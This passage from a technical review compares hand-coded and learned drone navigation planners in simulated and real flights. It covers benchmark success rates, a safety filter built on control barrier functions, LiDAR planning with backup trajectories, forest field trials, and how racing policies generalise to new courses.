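Yu and colleagues flew each planner ten times on each course. A flight counted as a success if the drone came within 1.5 metres of the goal without crashing. The table gives success rates for the course with the sharpest turns in each of five settings. In the multi-waypoint setting, the drone had to pass through points at different heights among walls and boxes.

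| Course | Turn score | FastPlanner | EGO-Planner | TGK-Planner | Agile | LPA | NPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.006 | 90% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Realistic forest | 0.02 | 90% | 90% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Realistic office | 0.008 | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Maze | 0.61 | 60% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Multi-waypoint | 0.94 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

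Across the five courses, the hand-coded planners completed 102 of 150 flights and the learned ones 103 of 150. Planners within each group differed more than the two groups did. FastPlanner completed 39 of its 50 flights, more than any other camera-based planner, and EGO-Planner completed 31. Yu and colleagues attribute FastPlanner's results to smoothing the whole trajectory and replanning quickly. But even the widest gap between these two, 60% against 20% in the maze, comes from only ten flights each, and a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in six if they were equally good.

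The groups differed most clearly in speed and smoothness. LPA completed all ten forest flights at an average of 9.0 m/s, while the hand-coded planners averaged 2.3 to 2.5 m/s. Part of this gap is due to the 3 m/s limit, which did not apply to LPA. The learned policies also changed their acceleration much more abruptly than the hand-coded planners, which wastes energy and makes a drone harder to control.

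Yu and colleagues conclude that learned policies have particular trouble with sharp corners and blocked views, but the success rates give little support for this. In the maze and multi-waypoint courses together, the hand-coded planners completed 30 of 60 flights and the learned ones completed 28. The paper lists a 30% success rate in the maze for LPA, a learned planner, while the FlightBench documentation lists 50%. With the documentation's figure, both groups completed 30 flights.

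Both groups failed in the maze for similar reasons. One wall hides a second wall and the space the drone must reach, so the second wall appears suddenly as the drone rounds the corner. A planner may also settle on a route that looks good from the drone's position but leads away from the opening. Even SBMT, which has the full map, completed only 60% of its maze flights, at an average of 8.7 m/s, while LMT completed 90%.

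The difficulty scores only partly predict these results. The realistic office scores about the same as the forest on all three measures, but the six camera-based planners completed 38 of 60 flights there, against 56 of 60 in the forest. The realistic forest scores much higher for narrowness and blocked view, yet the planners completed 53 of 60 flights there. Yu and colleagues describe the office as full of narrow gaps and sharp turns, which fits the flight results better than it fits the office's scores. The rows for the realistic office and the realistic forest may be swapped in the published table.

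The main limitation of FlightBench as evidence about unfamiliar surroundings is that the learned policies had practised in the test settings. According to the FlightBench documentation, the team fine-tuned Agile for each setting, using 100 additional flights. The training scripts for LPA and LMT are also specific to each scene. The hand-coded planners used one set of parameters throughout. FlightBench therefore tests planners on difficult layouts more than on new ones, and the practice may have favoured the learned policies. Practice may also help to explain LPA's speed, given that the simulated camera measured depth only up to 4 metres, roughly the distance a drone needs to stop from 9 m/s.

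### Delay in training and flights on hardware

A policy can fail on a familiar course if commands take effect later than they did in training. In the FlightBench test software, communication between programs adds about 45 milliseconds of delay, during which LPA flies about 30 centimetres at its average speed on the hardest multi-waypoint course. Yu and colleagues trained two versions each of LPA and LMT, one with random delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds (a form of domain randomisation) and one with no delay, then tested them on that course. Training with delays raised LPA's completion rate from 0% to 50% and LMT's from 30% to 90%.

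The team also flew EGO-Planner and Agile on a real drone. Some flights went through real clutter with all the software running on board. In others, the drone flew in an empty space while a simulator supplied the camera images, which let the team repeat three test courses safely. Both planners averaged 1.3 to 1.5 m/s on these courses, and Agile's score for abrupt changes in acceleration was 8 to 12 times EGO-Planner's. The flights confirm the difference in smoothness, but Yu and colleagues give no success rates for them, so they do not show which planner is more reliable.

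### Sixteen cluttered scenes at four speeds

Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested faster flight in denser clutter. They used 16 scenes, each 64 metres long and 32 metres wide, none of which had been used to train their policy. Twelve contained upright and slanted cylinders, frames and thin poles. The other four contained irregular obstacles generated from Perlin noise, a method for producing smoothly varying random patterns. The median distance from a point in free space to the nearest obstacle ranged from 1.24 metres in the most open scene to 0.49 metres in the densest.

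The hybrid system had four rivals. Besides EGO-Planner, they were:

- NavRL, which learned by reinforcement learning. Its network receives distances measured along a fan of rays through a hand-coded map.
- YOPO, short for "You Only Plan Once", whose network uses a depth image to choose among a limited set of short manoeuvres.
- DiffPhys, the differentiable-physics policy from Zhang, Hu and colleagues.

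Each planner made 160 flights at each target speed, with these success rates:

| Planner | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO-Planner | 70.6% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| NavRL | 43.1% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| YOPO | 26.9% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| DiffPhys | 70.6% | 55.6% | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| The team's hybrid | 96.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 56.9% |

At 3 m/s, EGO-Planner and DiffPhys each completed 113 flights, far more than NavRL or YOPO. Learned policies did not automatically do better in unfamiliar clutter at that speed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues think NavRL did badly because its training scenes were much more regular than the test scenes. Their own policy trained among shapes closer to those in the tests.

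At 5 m/s, the success rates of both NavRL and EGO-Planner fell sharply. Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute EGO-Planner's failures to the delay from repeated mapping and replanning. Planning time alone seems too short to explain them, because a drone at 5 m/s moves only about 13 centimetres during EGO-Planner's 25-millisecond cycle. The planner's settings may also have contributed, but they do not list the acceleration limit or obstacle clearance they gave it.

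### How the safety filter works

Before a command from the hybrid's learned policy reaches the flight controller, the safety filter computes the acceleration $a_{raw}$ that the command would produce, then finds the nearest obstacle point in the latest depth data.

Let $r$ be the vector from that point to the drone, and $r_{safe}$ the distance the drone must keep. The filter computes a barrier function:

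$$B = |r|^2 - r_{safe}^2$$

This is positive when the drone is far enough away and zero at the limit. A filter that waited for $B$ to reach zero would act too late, because a command changes the drone's acceleration and the drone needs time to slow down. The filter therefore also considers how fast $B$ is changing, $\dot B$, and how fast that rate is itself changing, $\ddot B$. It requires:

$$\ddot B + \alpha_1 \dot B + \alpha_0 B \ge 0$$

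When the drone approaches the obstacle, $\dot B$ is negative. The faster the approach and the smaller the remaining distance, the harder the drone must brake or turn to satisfy the condition. Engineers choose the constants $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_0$, which determine how early the filter intervenes.

If the obstacle is still and the drone's velocity is $v$, then $\dot B = 2\,r\cdot v$ and $\ddot B = 2|v|^2 + 2\,r\cdot a$. The condition becomes a simple limit on the acceleration $a$:

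$$2\,r\cdot a \ge -2|v|^2 - \alpha_1 \dot B - \alpha_0 B$$

Finally, among the accelerations that meet the limit, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command, $a_{raw}$, by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}|a - a_{raw}|^2$. If the command already meets the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a drone flies at 3 m/s straight towards a pole 2 metres away, with $r_{safe} = 0.5$, $\alpha_1 = 8$ and $\alpha_0 = 16$. Then $B = 3.75$ and $\dot B = -12$, so the filter requires braking at 4.5 m/s² or more. If the policy commands acceleration, the filter makes the drone brake at 4.5 m/s² instead. It leaves a command to brake at 6 m/s² unchanged.

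In the simulated tests, the filter altered the command in 13% of control steps, and each calculation took 0.09 milliseconds on average. Zhang, Lei and colleagues describe the result as a theoretical safety guarantee, but the guarantee holds only if the camera detects the obstacle and the drone delivers the required acceleration in time. The filter considers only the nearest point, so a correction away from one pole could send the drone towards another. The hybrid still failed in 43% of benchmark flights at 9 m/s, although some of those drones may have got stuck without hitting anything.

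### How much the filter adds

Zhang, Lei and colleagues built the system up in stages to measure what each part contributes. They flew each version 50 times in each of eight unfamiliar scenes, so each success rate below comes from 400 flights.

| Version | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for getting closer to the goal in a straight line | 51.8% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 0% |
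| Reward for progress along the shortest clear route | 62.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% | 43.8% |
| The same, plus a reward for approaching obstacles safely | 84.5% | 94.0% | 52.3% | 37.3% |
| The same, plus the safety filter in flight | 88.8% | 100% | 75.0% | 47.5% |

The filter raised the success rate by 4 percentage points at 3 m/s, 6 at 5 m/s, 23 at 7 m/s and 10 at 9 m/s. The gain at 3 m/s is small enough to be due to chance. At 7 m/s, where the filter helped most, the reward for safe approaches had brought no improvement. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that at high speed a small error in a command has large consequences, and that the network cannot learn to be precise enough from rewards alone.

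The route reward made an even larger difference at 9 m/s, raising the success rate from zero to 44%. It relies on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard hand-coded method for finding shortest paths, so hand-coded planning contributed to the learned policy's robustness even without the filter.

### Real flights and moving obstacles

Zhang, Lei and colleagues also flew the hybrid on a 15-metre indoor course, rearranging the obstacles before each flight. They made ten flights at each combination of four clutter levels and three target speeds, using a separate network for each speed. Every flight succeeded in the two easier levels. At 5 m/s, only one flight failed, in the hardest level. At 7 m/s, nine of ten flights succeeded in the second-hardest level and eight of ten in the hardest. The drone stayed close to its target speed, so slowing down does not explain these results.

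Zhang, Lei and colleagues flew EGO-Planner V2, a later version of the hand-coded planner, on the same kind of course. This is one of the few comparisons of learned and hand-coded navigation on real drones. They show three flights per planner at each target speed, with a different layout each time. EGO-Planner V2 crashed more often as the speed rose, but they give no overall success rate for it.

For flights in a forest, the researchers retrained the policy with fewer obstacles and a higher speed limit. The drone averaged 7 m/s over more than 35 metres. They do not say how many forest flights they made.

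The policy had trained only among stationary obstacles. In simulation, it succeeded in 64 of 100 flights among dense moving obstacles. Most failures happened when an obstacle approached from outside the camera's view, where neither the network nor the filter could detect it. The real drone avoided an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s, slower than walking pace, in all ten flights. These tests did not include a hand-coded planner.

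### Why the two benchmarks give different pictures

The main FlightBench comparison limited most planners to 3 m/s, a speed at which EGO-Planner also matched or outperformed three learned policies in the February 2026 results. Yu and colleagues varied the speed in one forest course, where the hand-coded planners again struggled at high speed. The two benchmarks therefore show the same general trend, but they don't establish how quickly a hand-coded planner's performance declines as speed increases.

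Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, found a much more gradual decline. They tested five planners in simulated forests with between two and eight trees per 100 square metres. Adding up the results for their four densities gives these totals, each out of 100 flights:

| Planner | 3 m/s | 6 m/s | 9 m/s | 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO-Planner | 97 | 72 | 30 | 16 |
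| Agile | 39 | 34 | 31 | 19 |
| YOPOv2, a later version of YOPO | 97 | 98 | 91 | 67 |
| The differentiable-physics policy | 100 | 100 | 93 | 89 |
| The team's own learned policy | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 |

EGO-Planner averaged 4.5 to 4.7 m/s at the 6 m/s setting and still completed 72% of its flights. Denser clutter probably explains part of its collapse in the February tests. When Li, Wang and colleagues raised the density to 16 trees per 100 square metres, EGO-Planner completed four of five flights at 4 m/s but only one of five at 6 m/s. Clutter also slowed the differentiable-physics policy. In their densest forest, with 25 trees per 100 square metres, it averaged 3.15 m/s at the 8 m/s setting. It also levelled off near 3 m/s in the February tests.

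Results also depend on how each planner is set up. Li, Wang and colleagues found that several rival planners did much worse outside the simulator and control software their developers had built them for. They therefore let each rival keep its original flight software and supplied all of them with images from the same scenes. Agile still completed only 9 of 25 flights at 3 m/s with four trees per 100 square metres, although Loquercio's team had reported a perfect record for the same policy at that speed and density. In FlightBench, after fine-tuning for each setting, Agile completed 90% to 100% of its forest flights. The depth images and tree shapes differed between these tests, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. A learned policy's published success rate may not carry over to another team's simulated forest.

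Depth measurements also affect the results. In *Stereo-Planner*, Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained planners among simple random obstacles and tested them in a forest and an industrial site with very different textures and lighting. Each planner flew 100 routes in each place. With perfect depth images and a commanded speed of 8 m/s, EGO-Planner V2 succeeded in 71% of forest flights and 79% of industrial ones, while YOPO V2, a learned planner, succeeded in 97% and 93%. Shen and colleagues blame EGO-Planner V2's failures on the same kind of map filtering that Loquercio's team blamed for FastPlanner's.

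In the next test, both planners used depth estimated by a neural network from a pair of cameras instead of perfect depth. A small version of the network gave inaccurate distances, and both planners did worse even at 4 m/s. A larger version was more accurate but raised the total processing time to about 80 milliseconds, and both planners' success rates dropped markedly as speed rose. A learned planner can therefore lose its advantage at high speed if its depth input arrives late.

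The team that runs a comparison may also influence the result, because it knows its own planner best and has more reason to tune it. Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested a planner of their own, as did Li, Wang and colleagues, and each team's planner had the highest success rate at almost every speed. Shen and colleagues' planner, which uses colour images from two cameras, succeeded in 95% of flights in both settings, close to or above YOPO V2's rate. *APG-Planner* (2026), from November, also describes a new learned planner, with success rates that match or exceed those of EGO-Planner, Agile and YOPO. In FlightBench and FLYINGTRUST, the two benchmarks whose organisers entered no new planner, neither learned nor hand-coded methods consistently did better.

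Li, Zhai and colleagues tested NavRL, the learned policy in FLYINGTRUST, as its developers had released it. On average across all the simulated drones, NavRL and FastPlanner both succeeded in more than 80% of forest flights. In a maze, the hand-coded planners succeeded in about 15% of flights and NavRL in less than 10%. The largest contrast was on a course where the drone had to descend quickly to pass under obstacles. EGO-Planner succeeded in 55% of flights there and NavRL in less than 5%. NavRL always turned right to avoid obstacles and did not descend as needed, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in its training.

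Some of these strengths and weaknesses also appeared in the tests of PILOT by Zhang, Xue and colleagues. Among tilted cylinders, NavRL scored 95% to EGO-Planner's 74% in the PILOT tests, and more than 75% to about 35% in FLYINGTRUST. At narrow openings, EGO-Planner did better in both, with 100% to NavRL's 81% in the PILOT tests and a slight lead in FLYINGTRUST.

In the PILOT tests, NavRL did worst in the arena with the fewest obstacles, succeeding in only 22% of flights. Zhang, Xue and colleagues suggest that its rays missed thin, isolated cylinders. The rays are 10 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 0.7 metres at a distance of 4 metres. EGO-Planner, which does not rely on such widely spaced rays, completed every flight in the same arena.

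## A hand-coded LiDAR planner in unfamiliar terrain

Most of the hand-coded planners in these benchmarks fell behind as speed rose, but their developers designed them mainly for depth cameras, which measure distance reliably over only a few metres. *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes SUPER, a small drone whose hand-coded planner uses LiDAR measurements. SUPER has flown at more than 20 m/s, and its planner kept up with the learned policy from Liu and colleagues at about 6 m/s in simulation.

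SUPER provides the strongest evidence for hand-coded flight through unmapped places. It is less clear how far its success carries over to other terrain, or how much of that success is due to the planner rather than the sensor. A related planner from the same laboratory, using the same model of LiDAR, failed in more than half of its flights in Finnish forest until engineers changed its code.

### From laser points to known-free space

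SUPER carries a Livox Mid-360, a 265-gram LiDAR that scans in every horizontal direction, from 7 degrees below the horizontal to 52 degrees above it. *SUPER Micro Aerial Vehicle Uses Lidar for Real-Time Navigation* (Lidar News, 2025) reports that it can detect a surface up to 40 metres away that reflects only 10% of the light. *FLAP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 metres as the recommended limit of a typical depth camera. Ignoring any delay, a drone that brakes at 10 m/s² can stop within 3 metres from at most 7.7 m/s, and within 40 metres from at most 28 m/s. The LiDAR's longer range therefore allows faster flight whatever algorithm uses it.

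Each laser measurement gives one point in space, and together the points form a point cloud. The points mark only surfaces, so a gap in the cloud could be clear air or a place the laser never reached. The software has to distinguish three kinds of space:

- Occupied space is where a laser ray hit something.
- Known-free space is what the rays passed through on the way.
- Unknown space lies behind obstacles, outside the sensor's view or beyond its range.

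Planners that use a grid map usually trace each LiDAR ray through the grid, raising the probability that the cell where the ray ends is occupied and lowering it for the cells the ray passes through. This can erase thin obstacles from the map. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* that many rays entering a cell that contains a wire miss the wire and continue, so the cell may be marked as free.

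SUPER plans directly on the point cloud, which preserves such details. It builds convex blocks of free space with flat faces. A position $p$ is inside a block if it satisfies

$$C\,p \le d$$

where each row of $C$ and $d$ describes one face. To avoid counting unscanned space as free, the software also takes account of the sensor's field of view. Lidar News puts the mapping time at one to five milliseconds, much less than EGO-Planner's grid map needed in FlightBench, though on a different computer. The blocks have a cost, because they leave out some free space and therefore some possible routes.

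### A fast trajectory and a backup

A planner must also make assumptions about unknown space. Treating all of it as free lets the drone fly fast, but the drone may detect a hidden obstacle too late to stop. Treating all of it as occupied makes the drone slow, because it must always be able to stop before leaving the space it has scanned.

In each planning cycle, SUPER computes a fast trajectory that may pass through unknown space and a backup that branches off from it in known-free space and stays there. Ren and colleagues credit the idea to an earlier planner, FASTER, in the notes to their published code, *SUPER* (2025).

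The drone follows the fast trajectory towards the branching point while the software processes new scans and computes the next pair. If the software finds a new pair in time, the drone switches to it. Otherwise, it takes the backup. As long as each new pair includes a valid backup, the drone can always avoid entering space it has not checked.

The branching point must leave enough room to brake. Zhang, Li and colleagues express this requirement as:

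$$\frac{|v|^2}{2a_{max}} + d_m \le D$$

Here $v$ is the drone's velocity, $a_{max}$ is a cautious estimate of its braking deceleration, $d_m$ is a margin for replanning and $D$ is the distance to the unknown space. With $a_{max} = 10$ m/s² and a 1-metre margin, a drone needs 2.25 metres of known-free space ahead at 5 m/s and 21 metres at 20 m/s. SUPER's motors can produce more than five times its weight in thrust, which allows it to brake harder than 10 m/s².

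The argument depends on four assumptions. Space marked as free must be empty and stay empty until the drone has passed. The drone must know its own position accurately and be able to follow the backup as planned. Even if all four hold, the argument covers only collisions, and a drone that keeps resorting to its backup may never reach its goal.

### SUPER in simulation and in the field

Ren, Zhu and colleagues report that SUPER's planning method reduced the failure rate by a factor of 35.9 compared with baseline planners, while flying faster and planning in half the time. This ratio alone does not show how reliable SUPER is, because a drop in the failure rate from 35.9% to 1% would give the same ratio as a drop from 3.59% to 0.1%.

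In an independent test, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared SUPER with their own planner, FLAP, and with a modified version of FASTER in a simulated winding corridor. All three planners are hand-coded. The team narrowed the LiDAR's vertical field of view in steps and flew each planner ten times at each setting. The speeds are averages over successful flights.

| Vertical view | SUPER | Modified FASTER | FLAP |
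|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 10 of 10, at 1.95 m/s | 10 of 10, at 1.56 m/s | 10 of 10, at 1.77 m/s |
| 30° | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, at 1.34 m/s | 10 of 10, at 1.49 m/s |
| 10° | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, at 0.89 m/s | 10 of 10, at 1.26 m/s |
| 0.2° | 0 of 10 | No feasible trajectory | 6 of 10, at 0.74 m/s |

With the widest view, SUPER was the fastest, and backup trajectories made up only 0.02% of the distance it flew. With a 30-degree view, it never got further than about 79% of the way. A quadrotor tilts forward to accelerate, which points the sensor's view downwards. If the view extends 15 degrees above the horizontal, the drone loses sight of the path directly ahead when it accelerates at more than about 2.6 m/s². Zhang, Li and colleagues think this left SUPER unable to find valid backup trajectories. The modified FASTER planner limited the drone's tilt and got through more slowly, while FLAP planned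 manoeuvres to look into unknown space before entering it.

SUPER also struggled with vertical routes, even with a 90-degree view. When its goal was directly overhead, it misjudged an obstacle in the blind zone above the drone. In a maze of U-shaped barriers, it got stuck flying backup trajectories close to a tall obstacle and did not explore the space below. Zhang, Li and colleagues had reason to look for cases that FLAP handled better, but these failures follow from SUPER's reliance on a wide view.

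*Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues, 2025) reviews forest experiments and gives the best account of SUPER's real flights. All eight flights succeeded, each covering roughly 550 metres or more, in light ranging from daylight to complete darkness. LiDAR supplies its own light, so it can still measure distances in the dark. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 63% to 100%.

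The target speed in these flights ranged from 5 to 20 m/s, and the actual speed from 5 to 12.5 m/s. The figure of more than 20 m/s is probably a peak or comes from another test. A University of Hong Kong press release (HKU, 2025) says SUPER navigates dense forests at night, but Karhunen and colleagues describe the eight flights' terrain as mostly open ground and simple forest with large gaps between the trees. In a separate test, SUPER followed a person among branchless trunks and leaning logs.

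SUPER also avoided thin wires in a test where a commercial camera drone failed. HKU reports that SUPER can avoid obstacles as thin as 2.5 millimetres. This is a strength because wires are hard to capture in grid maps and in coarse depth images from cameras.

### A related planner in two Finnish forests

Karhunen and colleagues also ran 93 flights of their own, using a planner called IPC. Two of IPC's developers, Yunfan Ren and Fu Zhang, also worked on SUPER. Like SUPER, IPC is hand-coded, but it does not use a pair of trajectories. The team's drone carried the same model of LiDAR as SUPER's. IPC's developers had reported more than ten successful flights at target speeds of 1 to 6 m/s, in a wood that Karhunen and colleagues judge to be sparse, with few low branches.

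The two test plots near Helsinki were much more cluttered. They had about 1,040 and 2,220 trees per hectare, mainly spruces with many dry, low-hanging branches. Each flight had a goal about 60 metres away. The team first flew the published code with only the changes needed to make its parts work together, then modified it and flew again.

| Forest and target speed | Published code | Modified code |
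|---|---|---|
| Medium, 1 m/s | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Medium, 2 m/s | 0 of 3 | 12 of 15 |
| Difficult, 1 m/s | 6 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Difficult, 2 m/s | Not flown | 5 of 15 |

The published code failed in 17 of its 33 flights. In five of the failures, a calculation produced invalid numbers and the flight controller turned off the motors. In six, the drone became unstable, mostly because the path search started from scratch each time and always chose the shortest route. A small change in the map could switch the shortest route from one side of a tree to the other, so the drone zigzagged and sometimes reached a state from which the controller could find no safe command. The controller then kept applying old commands until the drone crashed.

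To steady the route, Karhunen and colleagues changed the estimate that guides the search. For a grid cell $n$ within 5 metres of the start, it became:

$$h(n) = d_{goal}(n) + w\,d_{last}(n)$$

The first term is the distance to the goal, and the second is the distance to the previous path, weighted by $w = 150$. The search now favoured routes close to the one the drone was already flying. The team also added an emergency stop for invalid numbers.

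The rise from 6 to 15 successes in the difficult forest at 1 m/s is too large to attribute to chance, although leaf conditions also differed between the two sets of flights. It shows that engineers can find and repair specific faults in hand-coded software without collecting new training data. However, the team tested the repairs in the same two plots where it had found the faults, so the improvement may not carry over fully to another forest. The definition of success was also lenient, because it included flights in which the drone stopped near the goal after finding no route to it. Ten of the 15 successes in the difficult forest at 1 m/s ended that way.

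The planner had flown well elsewhere, but dry leaves on the ground caused ten of the modified system's 16 failures. The propellers blew the leaves into the air, an effect few simulators include, and the software mapped them as obstacles around the drone. The planner then started its path from the nearest free cell instead of the drone's true position, which could lead to violent manoeuvres.

### Missing measurements, tilted estimates and moving obstacles

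SUPER's safety argument can also fail when the laser misses a surface. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that the Mid-360 returned many invalid readings even when facing a wall it should have measured easily. They suspect that differences in reflectivity between materials also hide some thin obstacles. A missing reading may mean either clear air or a surface that returned too little light, so a planner that always assumes clear air will sometimes be wrong.

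Position errors are harder to notice because the map can look consistent even when all of it is misplaced. SUPER relies on a state estimator called FAST-LIO, which combines laser scans with motion measurements. Karhunen and colleagues used software built on a later version of it. After two flights, their software estimated the drone's height as 1.00 and 0.98 metres, but photographs showed that the two heights differed by about 30 centimetres. Taking off from a slope had caused an error in the software's estimate of which way was up. The team solved the problem by measuring the direction of gravity before each flight.

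The need to tune settings is another weakness. Ren and colleagues say in the notes to their code that SUPER has a great many parameters that need careful adjustment. In Finland, the published IPC code worked slightly better when it kept old obstacles in its map for longer, while the modified code worked better when it discarded them sooner. So the best value can change even when the sensor and the forest stay the same.

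Moving obstacles violate the assumption that free space stays free, but some hand-coded planners, such as FAPP, account for them. FAPP groups laser points into objects, estimates how fast each one is moving and plans around its predicted path. *OmniRisk* (2026) reports that FAPP avoided a single obstacle moving at 2 m/s in all 50 trials. With six obstacles moving at 10 m/s, it succeeded in only 8% of trials, compared with 84% for the learned policy.

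### Separating the sensor from the algorithm

FLAP's corridor tests show the effects of field of view and algorithm most clearly. SUPER succeeded ten times with a wider view but never with a 30-degree view. A different hand-coded algorithm succeeded ten times with the same 30-degree view. SUPER's results therefore depend on how well its planner suits its sensor.

Flights in real forests also show how much the software matters. Karhunen and colleagues describe an earlier camera-based drone with a hand-coded planner derived from EGO-Planner V2. It succeeded in 47% of 19 flights at a target speed of 1 m/s in dense forest. After improvements, it succeeded in eight of nine flights in a forest with 2,000 trees per hectare. The LiDAR drone improved from 6 successful flights out of 15 to 15 out of 15 in similarly dense forest at the same target speed. Better engineering greatly improved both drones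 without changing the type of sensor.

Learned policies can use LiDAR too. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning to output thrust and rotation rates 50 times a second. Its input combines the five most recent scans and gives the distance to the nearest point, up to 10 metres, in each of 3,200 directions around the drone. If a direction has no such point, the input is $20 - d_{unknown}$, where $d_{unknown}$ is the distance to the nearest unknown space. A value of 4 means an obstacle is 4 metres away, while 17 means unknown space begins after 3 metres. The input thus distinguishes known from unknown space, as SUPER's planner does.

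The team compared this policy with FastPlanner, EGO-Planner and EGO-Planner V2 in simulation, giving all four the same field of view and sensing rate. Each made 50 flights per setting on randomly generated maps that were not used to train the policy. All did well at 1 m/s. With a 4 m/s speed limit on the map with the most varied obstacle sizes, the learned policy succeeded in about 80% of flights and the others in fewer than 40%. This shows that LiDAR alone does not make a planner designed for slower flight reliable at higher speeds. However, Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute the hand-coded planners' results partly to their failure to account for unknown space. SUPER, which they did not test, does account for it.

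Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransNav*, also matched the sensing range and update rate across planners, with 20 flights each:

| Planner | Type | 60 static obstacles | 105 static obstacles | 10 static and 10 moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransNav | Learned | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| NavRL | Mainly learned | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| P2M | Learned | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| EGO-Planner | Hand-coded | 85% | 80% | 5% |
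| FAPP | Hand-coded | 80% | 40% | 70% |

The planners had different speed limits, so the percentages are not a strict ranking. Among the 105 obstacles, TransNav slowed to an average of 1.97 m/s, while EGO-Planner averaged 2.89 m/s. The large difference between TransNav and P2M still matters, because both are learned policies and their average speeds there were similar.

P2M and TransNav differ in their inputs and training. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Aided Flight Through Dynamic Clutters From Point To Motion*, designed P2M for moving obstacles. Its network receives a coarse map of 216 distances and an estimate of how the surroundings are moving. TransNav receives 2,400 distances and trained only among static obstacles. Zhu and colleagues think policies designed for moving obstacles rely too heavily on motion. The network's structure also matters. When they made TransNav process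 its distance map as a whole instead of in small patches, its success rate among 60 static obstacles fell from 100% to 50%.

On a real drone with a Mid-360 LiDAR, TransNav succeeded in all ten flights among static obstacles and in nine of ten with two obstacles moving at up to 2 m/s. It also passed a low wall and a door frame, shapes it had not been trained on.

The policy from Xu, Wu and colleagues also flew with a Mid-360, so it can be compared with SUPER. It dodged 10-millimetre wires indoors with a speed limit of 2 m/s and flew more than 25 metres among trees with a limit of 3 m/s. The team acknowledges that it did not always avoid thin obstacles, and suspects this was partly because the simulator left out the invalid readings that the real sensor produces. On the available evidence, SUPER has the better record with wires and at high speed, but its drone has unusually powerful motors,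 and nobody has flown the two systems on the same real course.

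## Racing on courses absent from training

In drone racing, a quadrotor must fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as quickly as possible. Researchers usually give the controller the position of every gate, so it does not have to search for a route as a drone in a forest does. A new course is therefore just a new arrangement of gates.

Until recently, racing policies trained by reinforcement learning usually crashed when the course changed. In 2026, a policy trained on about 3,000 generated courses completed roughly 70% of its simulated flights on new courses at racing speed. Hand-coded racing controllers aren't trained on courses, so they can't memorise them, but no study has measured their success rate on a comparable set of new courses. The closest thing to a direct comparison was flown at no more than 3 m/s and counted races won rather than laps completed.

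### Two tests for memorisation

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, examined policies each trained on a single course. Two tests suggested that such a policy had learned a fixed sequence of manoeuvres rather than a general skill of flying from one gate to the next. It could in principle have learned the general skill, because none of its inputs identifies the course. It receives the drone's velocity, attitude and rotation rates, its own previous command, and the relative positions of the next two gates.

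In the first test, the researchers took a policy trained on a course called Figure8 and added a gate on the path it already flew. The drone cleared the gate, then became unstable and crashed. The extra gate had changed the positions the network received, although the correct flight path was the same as before.

In the second test, a policy trained on a course called BigS flew a different course, Kidney. The first turn on BigS goes to the right. On Kidney, the drone also turned right at the first gate, which was the wrong way, and crashed.

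The researchers also looked at the critic, a second network that estimates during training how much reward the drone can expect from each position. The critic for a policy trained on a single course gave high values only to a narrow corridor through the gate, while the critic for a policy trained on many courses gave them to a much broader region.

Green and colleagues do not say how often they repeated the two tests, so the results show what can happen but not how often. Stronger evidence comes from flights on 40 new courses, where policies trained on a single course had a success rate of 0%.

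Training on several courses one after another does not solve the problem. When the researchers trained a policy on four courses in turn, its success rate on the earlier ones fell to zero after every switch, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

### Training on many courses at once

To prevent forgetting, Green and colleagues ran 96 simulated courses in parallel and used flights from all of them for each update to the network. They then needed a supply of good courses. Placing gates at random produces many courses that no drone could fly, so they wrote a generator that starts from a flyable path:

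1. It picks random points inside a box the size of the flight arena, keeping them a minimum distance apart and away from the edges.
2. It fits a smooth closed curve to the points.
3. It places gates at equal distances along the curve, each facing in the curve's direction.
4. It rejects the course and starts again if any two gates are too close together or a gate is too near the boundary.

Every course that passes these checks has at least one smooth path through all its gates. The generator also limits how sharply that path curves, so a real drone could probably follow it.

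The last part of the method replaces a course when the policy has stopped learning from it. A fixed reward threshold would not work, because a good lap earns more reward on some courses than on others. The program therefore checks whether the reward is still changing. For each course, it takes the last 600 rewards and computes Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between reward and time. This is close to 1 if the reward has risen steadily, close to −1 if it has fallen steadily, and close to 0 if it has levelled off. After each round of training, the program replaces the course with probability

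$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\,\rho^2}$$

A course with $\rho = 0.5$ has a 0.4% chance of replacement in that round, while one with $\rho = 0.03$ has a chance of about 53%. The rule can also remove courses that are too hard, since the reward is flat on those too. The program replaced about 3,000 courses during training. Using a Kalman filter to detect a flat reward instead worked equally well.

The researchers tested these ingredients separately, using a score that combines success and speed. Replacing stalled courses raised the score by about 10% compared with keeping the same 96 courses throughout, while replacing courses at random lowered it by 3%. The generator mattered much more, as placing gates at random instead halved the score.

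Weight decay, a standard technique that discourages large weights in the network, also seems to have helped more than course replacement. The best score without weight decay was about 0.11, compared with 0.165 for the full system. Giving the network a memory of earlier moments lowered the score by 13%.

### Success on 40 new courses

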